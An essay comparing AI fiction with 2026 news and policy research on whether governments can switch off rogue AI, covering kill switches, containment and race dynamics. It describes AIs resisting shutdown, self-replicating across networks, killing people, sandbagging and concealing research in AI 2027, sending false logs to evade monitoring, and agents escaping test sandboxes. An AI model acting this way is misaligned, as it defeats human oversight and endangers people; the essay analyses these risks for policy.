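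Fifteen years later, the team votes on a merger with a company that would give Cherry a physical body, and somebody votes no. According to Kinolab's *The Artifice Girl (2023)*, the others discuss using Cherry's data tracking to find out who it was, until Amos admits that he couldn't approve the merger without her consent. In *The Artifice Girl Finally Gives Us a Non-Alarmist AI Story*, Johnston sees this act as a debate over whether the team can get her consent and whether it should. Real consent is hard to get, because a program built to cooperate might agree to anything.

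Amos discovers that Cherry has been making art and poetry, and he presses her to disclose everything she can do. She gives in after he breaks the nose of Gareth, her maker. She is becoming a superintelligence, and she doesn't want a body for now. Amos is therefore right that somebody should ask her, though violence was a poor way to do it.

Decades later, Cherry has a child's android body and tells the elderly Gareth that the objective he gave her, catching abusers, makes her miserable. This casts doubt on anything she agreed to earlier, since she was judging each request by a purpose someone else had chosen. Gareth has a software patch that will remove the objective, and he urges her to accept it as a sign of trust. She has to choose while the objective is still in place, so even her consent to being released isn't entirely free. But the patch leaves her to decide what to do with her life.

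Cherry's unhappiness is easy to overlook because everyone in *The Artifice Girl* agrees that the team is doing good work, whereas the general in *D.A.R.Y.L.* knows that someone objects to what he is doing. Ritch said in Rue Morgue's *Writer/Director Franklin Ritch Discusses The Premiere Of His Film “THE ARTIFICE GIRL”* that people with the best intentions can have no idea whom they are harming.

### Pleas and faces

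A plea for life is weak evidence of a mind. An AI with a goal may beg for its life without feeling anything, because it can't achieve the goal if it is destroyed. COS begs in "Ghost in the Machine", and neither Mulder nor the viewer can tell whether it is suffering. The absence of a plea is also weak evidence that an AI lacks a mind. Golem XIV doesn't ask for mercy when it refuses to serve the Pentagon.

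Cherry's poems are somewhat better evidence than the Puppet Master's speech, because they don't help trap abusers and Amos had to discover them himself. But a program that has learned to imitate people might also write poems, even without an audience.

Viewers are likely to judge these claims partly by how the machine looks. Cherry resembles a nine-year-old, and Take One Cinema's *The Artifice Girl* describes her youthful face watching from a television screen while the adults argue. O'Malley (2023) writes in *The Artifice Girl* that the adults almost seem to have to keep reminding themselves that she isn't real. The Puppet Master, too, has a human form when it makes its claim, speaking from the damaged body of a woman.

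COS, by contrast, has no face and wins no sympathy. It is also a killer, so the comparison is unfair, and O'Malley's remark is a critic's impression of the characters, not a measurement of how viewers react. Still, if Daryl's brain had been in a server rack, the Richardsons would probably never have taken it home, and few viewers would have cried when the military ordered its destruction, even though its claim to life would have been just as good. An AI can win public acceptance without a face, as Webmind does, but Webmind is helped by having eliminated spam.

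Cherry's face is a particularly bad guide because Gareth designed it to deceive people. Looking like a child may also work against her. Adults want to protect children but don't let them make many decisions, so her appearance makes it easier to pity her than to take her refusal seriously.

O'Malley, discussing androids with implanted memories, also suggests that at a certain point it no longer matters what is real. Lamb's rule rests on a similar idea. But the garbage collector in *Ghost in the Shell* couldn't tell that his daughter was imaginary, and it mattered a great deal to him when the police told him. The Richardsons would probably care whether Daryl loved them or only behaved as if he did.

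### When a machine with rights is dangerous

Even if an AI plainly had a mind, officials would need to know whether it was safe. Daryl means well, but he can break into computer systems and once used a cash machine to put more than a million dollars in Andy's account. Cherry arranged her own discovery by giving the agents the hard disk that led them to Gareth, because she had decided that they should all work together. This turned out well, but Gareth learned only fifteen years later that his program had planned it.

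A government wouldn't have to release such an AI even if it had rights. Governments imprison people who have rights, and quarantine people who have done nothing wrong. They could also contain an AI, as long as someone other than its maker heard its case and reviewed it regularly. The Puppet Master might have accepted a trial, given its remark about the death sentence, but neither agency offered one.

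Recognition as a person might also give an AI less freedom than its defenders hope. Everyone accepts that Kusanagi is a person, yet she would have to return her artificial body and the augmented parts of her brain if she left Section 9. An AI that won its case in court could still depend on government computers to keep running.

Rights would matter most to the decision to erase an AI, but only if officials treated them as limits on what they may do, rather than as one more harm to weigh. The earlier calculation about Webmind gave no weight to its death. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it has a mind, and that killing a mind counts as a loss of 20, twice the good a friendly AI would do. If erasure always works, the minimum chance of hostility that justifies it rises only from 1% to (10 + 0.5 × 20)/1,010, or about 2%, because the possible disaster is so much larger than the loss of one mind.

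Finch didn't reason this way in *Person of Interest* when he refused to accept a prediction as grounds for murdering a congressman. Most people would agree with him that killing in self-defense is very different from killing someone who might become dangerous. If Webmind is a person, the same rule forbids Hume from destroying it on the evidence he has that Saturday morning. He could act once it attacked, but by then he might be unable to stop it.

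## Can the government still switch it off?

Every side in these arguments makes an assumption about whether the government can switch the AI off. Those who want to study the AI and those who want to erase it disagree about how long the off switch will keep working. Officials who want to use the AI count on being able to withdraw it if it misbehaves. The AI's defenders ask the government to spare it, which makes sense only if the government can still kill it.

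A reliable switch would also let officials turn the machine off for a while, an option that characters in these stories rarely consider. This would keep it from harming anyone without destroying evidence or killing a mind that may exist. The officials could argue for a year and then turn it back on. Whether they have such a switch depends mostly on where the AI is and who relies on it.

### Where the AI is and who relies on it

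If the AI is one machine in one building, officials can question it through a single terminal, cut its power overnight or destroy it. The main danger is a copy they don't know about, like the one Intel built in *The Andromeda Breakthrough*. Fortune (2026) described a small real example of a shutdown in March. Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her e-mails in bulk. It ignored her repeated orders to stop, so she shut it down. Presumably this worked because the agent was running somewhere she controlled.

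If copies of the AI have spread over a network, officials can't erase it without finding every copy. Containing it would mean cutting network links that other people need. Officials can still negotiate with the AI or study it, since one captured copy might reveal a lot about the others. Using it is less attractive, because a government can't easily keep an AI to itself when copies are running in other countries.

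If vital services depend on the AI, officials may know where it is and have a working switch but not dare to use it. Colossus launches missiles when the governments disobey it, but the AI doesn't have to be hostile. If it runs hospitals and power stations, turning it off could kill people even if it doesn't resist. Officials can then bargain with it, accept the deaths, or spend years building a replacement. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, counts this kind of dependence as an accidental loss of control, in which people have forgotten how to manage without the AI or can't agree to shut it off.

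### *The Adolescence of P-1*

Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) begins in 1974 at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where Gregory Burgess, an aimless student, becomes hooked on the university's IBM mainframe. After reading how a set of matchboxes can learn to play tic-tac-toe, he decides to write a program that learns to break into computers. The program follows telecommunications links from one machine to the next and records which attempts failed. It leaves a copy of itself, with everything it has learned so far, on every machine it breaks into.

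The university detects an early version and expels Gregory. He then rents time on commercial computers and teaches the program to hide, to avoid getting into trouble again. When it begins to spread, he sends a second program to kill it. The first program stops responding, and he concludes that it is dead.

Over the next three years, the program, P-1, learns to use the telephone system and works out that its main weaknesses are power failures and people. In 1977 it contacts Gregory, who is now a programmer in the United States, and tells him that it occupies about 20,000 mainframes, almost every computer in the country. Together they have 5,800 megabytes of memory. P-1 explains that Gregory's instructions to look for resources and avoid detection were enough like hunger and fear to start a mind.

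P-1 wants a safer home and has found Pi-Delta, a top-secret government computer in a building that can run for long periods without outside help. But it can't take control of Pi-Delta by itself. It also gives Gregory money to develop a new kind of computer memory that could hold all of P-1 in one place. Gregory, his wife, Linda, and an engineer named Hundley set up a company to build it.

The government learns of P-1 only because of the break-in at Pi-Delta. A naval investigator named Burke works out that the intruder is a program and traces it to Gregory. Under threat of prison, Gregory and Hundley go to the site and persuade P-1 to work as its security guard. P-1 compiles personality profiles of everyone it deals with and decides Burke is dangerous. It alters a flight controller's screen, so the controller gives the wrong instructions and Burke's plane crashes.

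The military then decides that P-1 is unstable and attacks the building. P-1 tries to escape over microwave links, but soldiers notice and destroy the antennas. It sets off some of the explosives it has planted for its own defense, then agrees to let the soldiers in to avoid more deaths. They start laying charges in the computer room, and Gregory dies trying to stop them. P-1 detonates the remaining explosives and destroys everything. Months later, Linda sadly types "p 1" on a terminal at Waterloo. As she turns to leave, the terminal prints the Pig Latin for "cool it".

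The military's plan is better than the ending suggests. P-1, an AI running on 20,000 computers, wanted a single secure home, and by moving toward one it gave the soldiers something to attack. The soldiers also thought of the antennas, but they could not check what remained on the other computers. Gregory made the same mistake in 1974, when he took P-1's silence as proof of its death. Linda only learns that P-1 is alive when it chooses to tell her.

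Gruetzemacher separates containing an AI from removing it for good, whereas the soldiers treat them as one task. He warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once people relax the restrictions. To guard against this, Ryan's officers would have had to inspect almost every mainframe in the United States, most of which they didn't own.

### *Transcendence*

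In Wally Pfister's film *Transcendence* (2014), an anti-technology group called R.I.F.T. shoots Will Caster, an AI researcher, with a bullet containing polonium, which leaves him about a month to live. His wife, Evelyn, uploads his mind into an experimental computer. Their friend Max Waters doubts that the result is really Will and wants to shut it down. Evelyn sends him away, connects the machine to the internet by satellite, and escapes before R.I.F.T. destroys the equipment. The government learns that the AI exists only after the one chance to stop it easily has passed.

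With Evelyn's help, the uploaded Will spends two years building a research center in a desert town. He makes great advances in medicine and energy, and creates microscopic particles that heal people. But the particles also let him control the minds of people who carry them, which begins to frighten Evelyn. An FBI agent, Donald Buchanan, and a government scientist, Joseph Tagger, visit the center and decide they have to stop him. By then he has spread through the world's networked computers. Buchanan and Tagger join forces with R.I.F.T., the group that killed Will, and Max helps write a virus that will delete Will's source code but also bring down the technology civilization depends on.

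Evelyn agrees to carry the virus into the center and have Will upload her mind. He detects it at once. The attackers' artillery destroys much of his power supply and fatally wounds her, and the leader of R.I.F.T. threatens to kill Max unless Will takes the virus. Will has only enough power left to heal Evelyn or upload the virus, not both. She tells him Max shouldn't die for what they have done, so he uploads it. Will and Evelyn die, and power fails around the world. Three years later, Max finds that a few of Will's particles have survived in the Casters' garden, inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

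The argument for accepting this loss is that people can rebuild a power grid but might never recover from being controlled by Will. His particles were spreading through water and wind, and he might soon have been able to control everyone, after which nobody could have changed their mind about him.

However, the film doesn't show that Will meant to do this, and it shows little of the harm the blackout caused. Gruetzemacher notes that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe, and that losing power could cut off life support. Showing this would have made Buchanan look much worse. In the earlier example about Webmind, a shutdown that did half as much harm as a hostile AI would raise the threshold for erasure from about 1% to about 50%, even if erasure never failed.

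The plan also succeeds only because Will cooperates. A hostile AI would have noticed the virus just as quickly, refused it and let Max die. The attackers' weapon therefore worked only on an AI that cared about people, the kind they had least reason to kill. They couldn't have known this beforehand, but it means their success doesn't show that the plan was sound.

Like Buchanan's choice, Gruetzemacher's most severe class of response includes shutting down power and production, and accepts catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher would have governments reduce that damage in advance by protecting supplies of food, medicine and electricity, preparations that Buchanan lacks. Officials would then be more willing to order a shutdown, and fewer people would die if the order turned out to be a mistake.

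### The escapes of 2026

Nothing reported in 2025 or 2026 comes close to P-1, but AI agents broke into other people's computers during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of the company's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026). Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that these were research models with reduced safeguards, and that OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or the operation of its products.

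Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained access to outside companies. An article from Rep. Lieu's office arguing for a kill switch says that OpenAI's models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, whereas an outside contractor had mistakenly given Claude access. Freedom Bunker instead traces all of these incidents to one contractor, whose test systems were connected to the internet although the models had been told they were in a simulation. If so, some of the models may have attacked real companies while believing that the companies were part of the exercise. That would still be a serious failure, but very different from P-1's determination to survive.

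More cases emerged as OpenAI kept looking. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI's review found 53 instances in which users' images had ended up on outside hosting sites. On 20 September, a research agent got around its internet restrictions to contact an outside chatbot. Five days later, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with other work in which they used tools, while it checked its fixes.

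The novelists were right that people would find out late and would not know how far the problem extended. Anthropic learned of break-ins dating back to April only when another company's trouble prompted it to look. Similarly, Gregory has to ask the program in *The Adolescence of P-1* how many computers it has taken over.

They were less accurate about hardware. The computer magazine *BYTE* complained in 1981 that Ryan expected too much of 1970s mainframes. The objection still partly holds, because the largest models need many expensive chips and can't hide in the spare capacity of ordinary office computers. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) explains that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. An AI could therefore run in many places too small to have trained it, and these are harder to spot.

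An agent can also be much smaller than the model behind it. The program that carries out the tasks may run on a laptop while the model that makes the decisions runs in a data center. Stopping the program on one machine may achieve little if it can restart on another, but the program can't do much without a model. According to Gulf News, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August that emergency controls may need to cut the link between agents and the infrastructure running their models.

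OpenAI could do this because it controlled the computers its models ran on. In most of these stories, the maker has lost that power by the time the government arrives. Gregory's attempt to kill P-1 fails in 1974, and Wilczek can't log in to COS.

Published models are a harder problem, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) says that stolen weights cannot be "unreleased", and the same is true of weights that a company gives away. P-1 had to break into every computer it used, whereas people install these models willingly. A government that fails to recall a published model can't ensure that nobody will run it. However, the weights do nothing until someone does, so the government has not necessarily lost control of an AI.

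To survive as P-1 does, an AI would have to copy itself, find hardware for the copy and keep it running while people tried to remove it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) lists autonomous replication among the warning signs that researchers have identified in advanced models. It also cautions that a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. A model that copies itself in a laboratory has done only part of what P-1 does, since nobody there is trying to remove the copy. Colgan and colleagues go further, noting that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. They mention this only as a limit on their analysis, because cutting power to one building would not stop such an agent.

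### Cutting the power

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single plug. It also quotes President Trump, who has said that people will always have something to stop a rogue robot: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Companies are instead trying layers of defenses that detect suspicious behavior, stop the agents and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic procedure wouldn't have to wait for approval, but it could shut down a harmless system before anyone had looked at the evidence.

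Colgan and colleagues examined what the American government could do if the companies' own defenses failed, and ranked the possible responses from the most precise to the most damaging.

| Response | Who would carry it out | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for signs of trouble | The developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
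| Disconnect the AI and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the data center | Its operator | The operator refuses or doesn't respond, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Many private companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
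| Cut off the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the data center running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Their main example involves a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that people can identify. A medium-sized company adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in a rented data center. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments it describes as consulting fees. It sends the company false logs, so the company's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. P-1 also exploits people's trust in a display it controls when it changes the flight controller's screen.

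Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI's power quickly, even if they knew which building it was in. If private companies didn't act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go to court. Even a successful order to disconnect the building from the grid might not be enough, because data centers have their own backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

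Colgan and colleagues accept that officials facing the collapse of civilization might quickly disregard these legal obstacles. Hume would probably do so in *Watch*, but the Secretary of State would not, because she has seen no disaster yet. The law is most likely to delay a government in the early stages, when switching the AI off would do the least damage.

Cutting the power would also do little against an AI that has spread around the world. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, explored three options that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice: producing an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, shutting down the global internet, or deploying a specialized AI against the rogue one. Like Buchanan's virus, the first two would harm many people who had nothing to do with the AI. The third would require officials to trust another AI during the emergency.

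### What officials say they lack

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined how the American government might learn that a company was losing control of an AI. Outside evaluators relied on developers to give them access voluntarily. An executive order required companies to report some test results but didn't require them to run safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025. In the scenario Wasil and colleagues wrote to test these arrangements, worried employees don't know whom in the government to call.

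Wasil and colleagues recommend that within 48 hours of detecting the danger, the government should halt development of the AI, secure its weights and bring together technical and national security experts. This plan is close to the fictional seizure, and much more orderly than Burke's. But it depends on the government learning about the AI while only one company has the weights. They therefore also propose a staffed hotline, regular interviews with developers' employees, inspectors inside the companies, and emergency drills.

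RAND has since run an exercise of this kind, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In four two-hour sessions, participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate or reveal what they want.

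In every session, participants first wanted to know who had attacked. A Chinese attack would be an act of war, whereas stopping a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China, and they didn't think the United States could prepare for both. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems without shutting down everything, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do this. They had no list of the infrastructure that most needed disconnecting and no plan for disconnecting it. Even during the attack, some wanted to capture copies of the AI to study.

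This exercise is also a story, and its writers decided how far the agents had spread before anyone could respond. Participants who said that stopping the agents might be nearly impossible were partly reacting to that decision. Their remarks about missing plans and equipment are better evidence, because the plans and equipment would be missing whatever the AI did. But only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were mostly analysts. The sessions also took place in spring 2025, before the break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies.

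Officials would also have to decide when an incident had become an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for this in the companies' safety frameworks, and no consensus on which abilities make a loss of control likely. If officials wait for proof, the AI may by then control too many resources to be contained.

By late 2026, politicians were trying to write such rules. On 23 November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* described three proposals from California and Congress, none of which had become law. All three relied on someone being able to recognize an imminent catastrophe and act on it. A required kill switch for advanced AI had support in both parties and from some companies, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), although experts doubted that anyone could turn off every AI system.

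In September, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. China put AI security incidents in its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing makes it easier to ask which officials are responsible, but it doesn't show that China could stop a rogue AI.

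Some critics worry more about governments acting too readily. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that many American states define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any man-made threat to life or property. A governor who declares one can often suspend regulations and commandeer private property. The institute wants objective triggers for emergency powers and limits on how long they last. It doesn't think a company's internal warning should be enough without independent scrutiny.

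This is hard to reconcile with Colgan and colleagues' conclusion that state officials have no quick, lawful way to cut the power. A governor might claim the authority under a law written for floods, and a court might later disagree. In the meantime, the data center could keep running on its own generators.

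## Is the rival real, and what does the race do to the decision?

Officials who can switch an AI off may still refuse because they believe another country is about to finish its own. To judge whether refusing is right, they need to know how close the other country is and whether it would stop if they did. Characters in these stories argue much more about how close the other country is than about whether it would stop.

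### *Colossus*

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, set in the 1990s, the rival is real. Charles Forbin, a computer expert, has finished the American defense computer, and the President gives it irreversible control of the nuclear arsenal. The President thinks an unemotional machine that nobody can break into will keep the country safer than he could, and he dismisses Forbin's doubts about giving a machine that much power.

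After the President announces Colossus to the world, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, and the Soviets reveal Guardian. Each machine asks for a direct link to the other. Forbin agrees because the request seems to fit Colossus's defensive mission, and both governments approve. The machines begin with mathematics but are soon exchanging scientific theories that no human has thought of, too quickly for either country's scientists to follow. The President and the Soviet Chairman then cut the link to protect their military secrets.

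The machines demand that the link be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the link is working again. The leaders give in and the machines destroy the missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

Forbin and Kupri, Guardian's creator, secretly plan to disable both countries' warheads gradually during routine maintenance. The machines have Kupri and other Soviet scientists killed. Colossus watches Forbin constantly, so he pretends to have an affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, who carries his messages. Colossus discovers the sabotage anyway, detonates the altered warhead in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment. Colossus, which has already announced that it rules the world, assures Forbin that he will come to respect and even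 love it. He vows "Never!", but the novel ends on a less certain "Never?"

Anyone who had argued for building Colossus because the Soviets might build one too would have been right about the Soviets, but the danger came from giving the weapons to a machine that nobody could overrule. Rivalry gave each country a reason to do that, because an enemy can hope to frighten officials into calling off a deterrent they control. Once both countries had given up control, their rivalry also made the machines stronger, since Colossus could punish Americans with a Soviet missile.

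The two governments cooperate surprisingly well once they are frightened. The leaders agree to cut the link, and Forbin and Kupri turn out to have had the same worries about their machines. But the secrecy that hid each project from the other country also kept them from sharing those worries while their advice might still have mattered.

The race doesn't explain everything, because even without Guardian, Colossus would have had the American missiles and could have threatened people with them. Jones also made the two sides conveniently alike. A real rival might be years behind, or have no scientist as worried as Kupri.

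### *Red Heart* and the obedient machine

Max Harms's novel *Red Heart* (2025) is set in the rival's laboratory. According to the publisher's description in NetGalley's *Red Heart* (2025), Chen Bai returns to China after years abroad to infiltrate a secret government laboratory in the mountains of Guizhou and pass its research to the CIA. He poses as an expert in alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match its makers' intentions. The laboratory has built Yunna, the first AI with general abilities like a person's. Bai expected a terrible weapon, but Yunna seems to offer a peaceful future, and he begins to worry that both governments see her only as a tool.

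Harms made Yunna corrigible, meaning willing to be corrected, changed or shut down by those in charge of her. Lunt explains in *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It* that Yunna's core value is to let her "principal", the person she answers to, understand her and modify her however he likes. When Bai says something embarrassing and asks her not to tell her principal, she replies that she will tell him and will also report that Bai tried to keep it secret.

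A corrigible AI does more than follow orders. It would let people switch it off halfway through carrying out an order, whereas an AI intent on finishing might resist. It would also volunteer information its principal had not thought to ask for, which the general in *Golem XIV* complains that Golem failed to do.

A government with a corrigible AI could answer Colonel Hume, who warned in *Watch* that even a benevolent AI might change, by saying that it could change the AI back. But corrigibility gives no protection against the government that controls the AI. In a race, a safer Chinese machine could therefore look more threatening to Washington. The two countries would have a common interest in preventing an AI from escaping the laboratory, because it would endanger both, but an AI that did exactly what Beijing wanted would be a dependable weapon.

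Who such an AI should obey therefore matters as much as whether it obeys. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* finds the novel's treatment of this frustratingly brief. Harms suggests that giving an AI several principals causes problems, and implies that people might have to give up hope of large numbers of them influencing the leading AI, but the reviewer thinks he does little to justify this. One problem is that two principals may give opposite orders, or one may order the AI to stop listening to the other. A single principal avoids such conflicts but has nobody to restrain him.

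The reviewers disagree about how believable Yunna is. Bayesian Investor calls her a decent depiction of how corrigibility would work if someone built it well, though not detailed enough to replace technical writing on the subject. Lunt had trouble believing in her corrigibility, because nobody knows how to give an AI any specific value and this one seems no easier than the rest. That objection is about how the laboratory could have made Yunna, so her behavior could still be a useful guide to what a government should want.

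The race itself is less clear. Bayesian Investor asked what evidence supported the characters' reports of urgency, and thought the story would have ended sooner if they had felt it. The reviewer accepted that realistic evidence might be too subtle for readers to follow, but an official would have to decide on evidence just as subtle.

Bai's mission could also speed up the race. If he tells the CIA only that Yunna is peaceful, he may ease tensions. If he sends the research, he helps the Americans build their own Yunna, and the Chinese will have good reason to hurry if they find out.

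### *AI 2027* and the two-month lead

The officials in *AI 2027* know much more about their rival. In mid-2026 DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. The Chinese government merges the country's AI research into one project beside a nuclear power station, and its spies steal an OpenBrain model in February 2027. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little immediate damage because the Chinese have cut the site off from outside networks. By August DeepCent is two months behind, and China has approached the US about an arms control treaty without reaching an agreement.

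In September an older OpenBrain model, Agent-3, notices two strange things while checking the work of the newest, Agent-4. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment research tasks when random noise disturbs them, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to do the work badly. Probes that detect what the copies are thinking about also keep picking up deception and AI takeover, sometimes when the copies have no reason to think about either. OpenBrain's safety team has separately and deliberately trained some models to be disloyal, and found that its usual methods would neither cure disloyalty nor reliably detect it.

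Less worried researchers reply that the probes often give false alarms, and that even a disloyal Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 watches it in a secure data center. The first point is reasonable, but the second isn't very reassuring, because Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity and is much smarter than Agent-3.

A whistleblower then leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Foreign governments, including China's, demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Their opponents say the evidence is inconclusive and a slowdown would give away America's lead, unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The opponents consider both unlikely.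 The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and monitoring while the work continues at almost full speed.

China's demand for a pause proves little, since a country that is behind in a race always has a reason to ask the leader to stop. But China had also sought a treaty before the leak, when there was more time to negotiate, and the Americans preferred to extend their lead. The committee is told that it is now too late for a treaty, but that is partly because the government chose not to pursue one earlier.

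The committee also needs to know how much delay a two-month lead allows, and the scenario's figures allow a rough estimate. OpenBrain's AIs sped up its research on better algorithms about tenfold in June and about 25-fold by August, so in those two months the company did research that would have taken 20 to 50 months without AI help. DeepCent's AIs were giving it a tenfold speedup in August. If OpenBrain had stopped and DeepCent had continued at that pace, DeepCent would have caught up in two to five months. It would probably have taken nearer two, because its AIs would have improved along the way.

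The argument against slowing down combines the decision to spend a few weeks on tests with the decision to build a replacement for Agent-4. The committee probably has time for the tests. Building a replacement would take longer and use up more of the lead, but the committee could wait for the test results before deciding on it.

### Six votes to four

In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory through which its copies communicate, so they have to message one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate versions of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. The versions contradict one another. It emerges that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read an AI's thoughts and had hidden the method so that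 it could make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts it down. All this happens in October, so the tests take only weeks.

A skeptical reader may wonder why Agent-4 lets the committee lock its memory. Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics, or the committee might have acted before it noticed. Both are possible, but a real committee couldn't count on either.

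Safer-1, the replacement for Agent-4, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December DeepCent has caught up. The President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which then has about five times as much as DeepCent. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a 200-fold speedup to DeepCent's 150-fold, so a country with more computing power could lose its lead and regain it.

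American caution doesn't make China cautious. DeepCent's leaders know about Agent-4 and suspect that their own model is disloyal too, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. They choose an alignment method that everyone present thinks will probably work. China also considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but neither government wants to be seen as giving in, and neither trusts the other to be honest, so they agree on nothing.

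The committee must also decide whom the AI obeys, the question Harms left open. All its members must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals, and each can read the others' conversations with the AI. This makes it harder for one member to plot against the others, but it doesn't protect people outside the committee. The superintelligence ends up loyal to this group of company leaders and officials, according to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025).

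In the race ending, the vote is six to four to continue, according to Knowt's study notes, *AI 2027*. Two members changing sides would be enough to produce the other ending. Agent-4 makes its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. The American and Chinese superintelligences later negotiate an apparent peace agreement between their countries that is really a bargain between the two machines. In TBPN Digest's account, the AI then has factories build robots as fast as America built bombers in the Second World War. Once there are enough, it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

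The bargain closely resembles the one between Colossus and Guardian. In both stories, governments that could not trust each other relied on machines that could reach an agreement. The Americans in the race ending stay ahead of China but gain nothing from it.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the outcome they found most plausible, and then the slowdown ending to show how people might keep control. They prefer slowing down to racing but don't recommend everything that happens in the slowdown. They invented both DeepCent and the two-month gap. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls the scenario speculative science fiction, which is fair, although Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect people to check it against events.

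They have already revised it. According to notes on the scenario's website, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published it, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers a year and a half later, though they still thought 2027 a serious possibility. That December they replaced a graph because they had generated its curve incorrectly.

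AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also reconsiders who the competitors are. It notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals only one month behind. If the nearest competitors are American, the committee's problem changes a great deal. Fear of China would be a poor reason to let American companies race one another, and a president could order them to slow down together, or buy them out as in the slowdown ending, without a treaty or a war.

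### Who the rival is in other countries' stories

A writer's nationality may affect who the rival is, though a few works can't establish a pattern. Jones was British but gave the two great machines to other countries. Britain loses the Isle of Wight, which Colossus clears of its residents to make room for an even more advanced computer. Britain is also a lesser power in *A for Andromeda*. In American works, the United States is more often the leader, or expects to be, and fears that someone will steal or seize what it needs to stay ahead.

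Stanisław Lem wrote *Golem XIV* in communist Poland but set it in the United States, with the Soviet Union as the rival. Golem is indifferent to the competition that produced it. In the Japanese film *Ghost in the Shell*, the Foreign Ministry falsely blames America for the Puppet Master, and Section 9's real rival is another part of the Japanese government.

*Red Heart* shows the race from the Chinese side, but Harms isn't Chinese. Lunt, who claims no expertise on China, found the portrayal convincing. In the publisher's advance praise on NetGalley, Alexis Wu, a translator who grew up in China, says the book avoids exoticizing the country. Wu's comment is useful, although publishers print only favorable advance comments. The novel is still better evidence of how a well-informed outsider imagines Chinese officials than of how those officials think.

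A Chinese novelist could make a good plot out of *AI 2027* by telling it from China's side. In the scenario, the United States restricts chip sales, attacks China's computers, turns down treaty talks and asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centers. Chinese officials in the novel would argue over whether the Americans were really about to build a superintelligence, and they would have better reason to believe it than the Americans had to believe the same of China.

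### What the rival does to the odds

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how a rival can change the decision. Suppose officials think that continuing to use their AI carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, and they count a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from continuing is then 300.

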